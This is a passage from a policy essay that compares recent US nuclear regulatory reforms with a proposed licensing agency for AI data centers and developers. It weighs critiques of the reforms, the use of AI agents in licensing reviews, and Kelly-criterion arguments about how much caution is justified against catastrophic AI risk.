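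| Part 57 | Fast route for microreactors | Proposed |

Some of these changes did not come from the executive order. Part 53 goes back to the 2019 act, although the final version drops the term ALARA, which was in the proposed version. The NRC proposed the environmental exclusions in July 2024, and National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) describes them as separate from the order. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls the October rule on test data the first major change to reactor rules that the agency completed under the order. The most far-reaching changes are still proposals, and there is no experience yet of how the finished ones affect safety.

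### Objections to the reforms

The Union of Concerned Scientists objects mainly to the NRC's loss of independence. When the president signed the order, Lyman warned that it would compromise the NRC and make a serious accident more likely. In June 2025 the president fired Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. An official who can be fired for an unwelcome decision may approve a plant too readily, the opposite of the error the reforms aim to correct.

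Under its new rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC gives up regular outside review of license renewals and of its own safety research. In return, The Vanguard USA reports, the agency expects to save $350,000 to $400,000 a year, less than 1 percent of the American Action Forum's estimate for a single plant. The time saved could be worth more, but the small sum suggests that the committee was never a major cause of high costs.

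The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, objects in its November 2025 report *Fission for Algorithms* that the government is loosening nuclear safety rules to supply electricity to data centers, with competition against China as the justification. The report also warns against using generative AI to write licensing documents, because errors could get through if nobody reviews the documents carefully. Heidy Khlaaf, one of its writers, had previously argued for nuclear-style safety assurance in AI.

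Dave and colleagues propose that AI agents for the applicant and the regulator exchange questions and answers directly, while people make the important decisions. They estimate that this would cut a 42-month review to 15 months and reduce its cost from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. These projections are backed by a working pilot, but no one has licensed a reactor this way.

The best AI tools for reading a safety case would come from the companies applying for licenses, which creates a conflict of interest for an AI licensing agency. The agency could use these tools to check that documents were complete and to find changes between versions. A person should sign every safety finding, and the agency should not rely on a developer's own model to review that developer.

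The loss of staff may be the most serious objection. The NRC has been losing experienced people while its deadlines get shorter. According to Dave and colleagues, hiring took an average of 148 days in 2023. That is almost as long as the example campus takes to open its first hall. An AI agency would also have to compete with companies that pay engineers several times a federal salary. Congress already lets bank regulators pay more than most agencies can, and it should do the same for an AI agency. It should also bar reviewers from taking a job with a company for a year or two after they rule on its application.

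Independence is harder to write into law, since a president may be able to remove the agency's leaders even if the statute forbids it. Requiring the technical staff to publish their findings before the leaders decide would be a partial safeguard, because the leaders could then overrule the staff only in public.

### When too much caution may be worth it

In his 2023 essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, the writer Scott Alexander answered the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had pointed out that opponents of nuclear power were sure they were saving the world, but their success led to more burning of fossil fuels. Alexander agreed that nuclear power had been a good bet but thought AI was a different kind of bet.

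If a catastrophe with advanced AI might leave nobody to continue, an agency that wrongly blocked many safe projects could still be better than one that wrongly allowed a single fatal one. A reactor accident, even one as bad as Chernobyl, destroys part of what civilization has, and people can learn from it and continue. The Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to stake on a favorable gamble, illustrates the danger of risking everything. Under this rule, a gambler with a 75 percent chance of doubling each stake and a 25 percent chance of losing it stakes half of their money each time. A gambler who stakes everything has only about a 6 percent chance of having any money left after ten rounds.

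One reply is that caution has dangers of its own. Alexander made this point himself later that year, when he estimated about a 20 percent chance that AI destroys the world, but a more than 50 percent chance of disaster or steep decline within a century without AI. He favored short, carefully designed pauses over a permanent stop. Slow licensing in one country could also move the work to places with no licensing, much as utilities without reactors turned to coal.

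Regulators can also be cautious without being slow. The request at FitzPatrick waited for years, and the wait itself made nobody safer. Alexander's argument justifies strict standards, a burden of proof on the applicant and a willingness to refuse, but it does not justify delays in reviewing applications. It also applies mostly to the developer's license, because training and using a model could cause that kind of catastrophe, while the review of a data hall deals mainly with theft.

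The remaining disagreement is about the size of the risk. A 12-month review would cost the example campus about $2.4 billion by leaving its halls idle. At $1 trillion per disaster, the review would break even by reducing the chance of one by 0.24 percentage points. Someone who thinks the campus has a 5 percent chance of causing such a disaster could easily accept that cost, but someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent should reject it even if the review eliminated the risk. Alexander would fairly object that no sum of money represents the end of civilization, but an agency that treated the loss as infinite could never approve anything.
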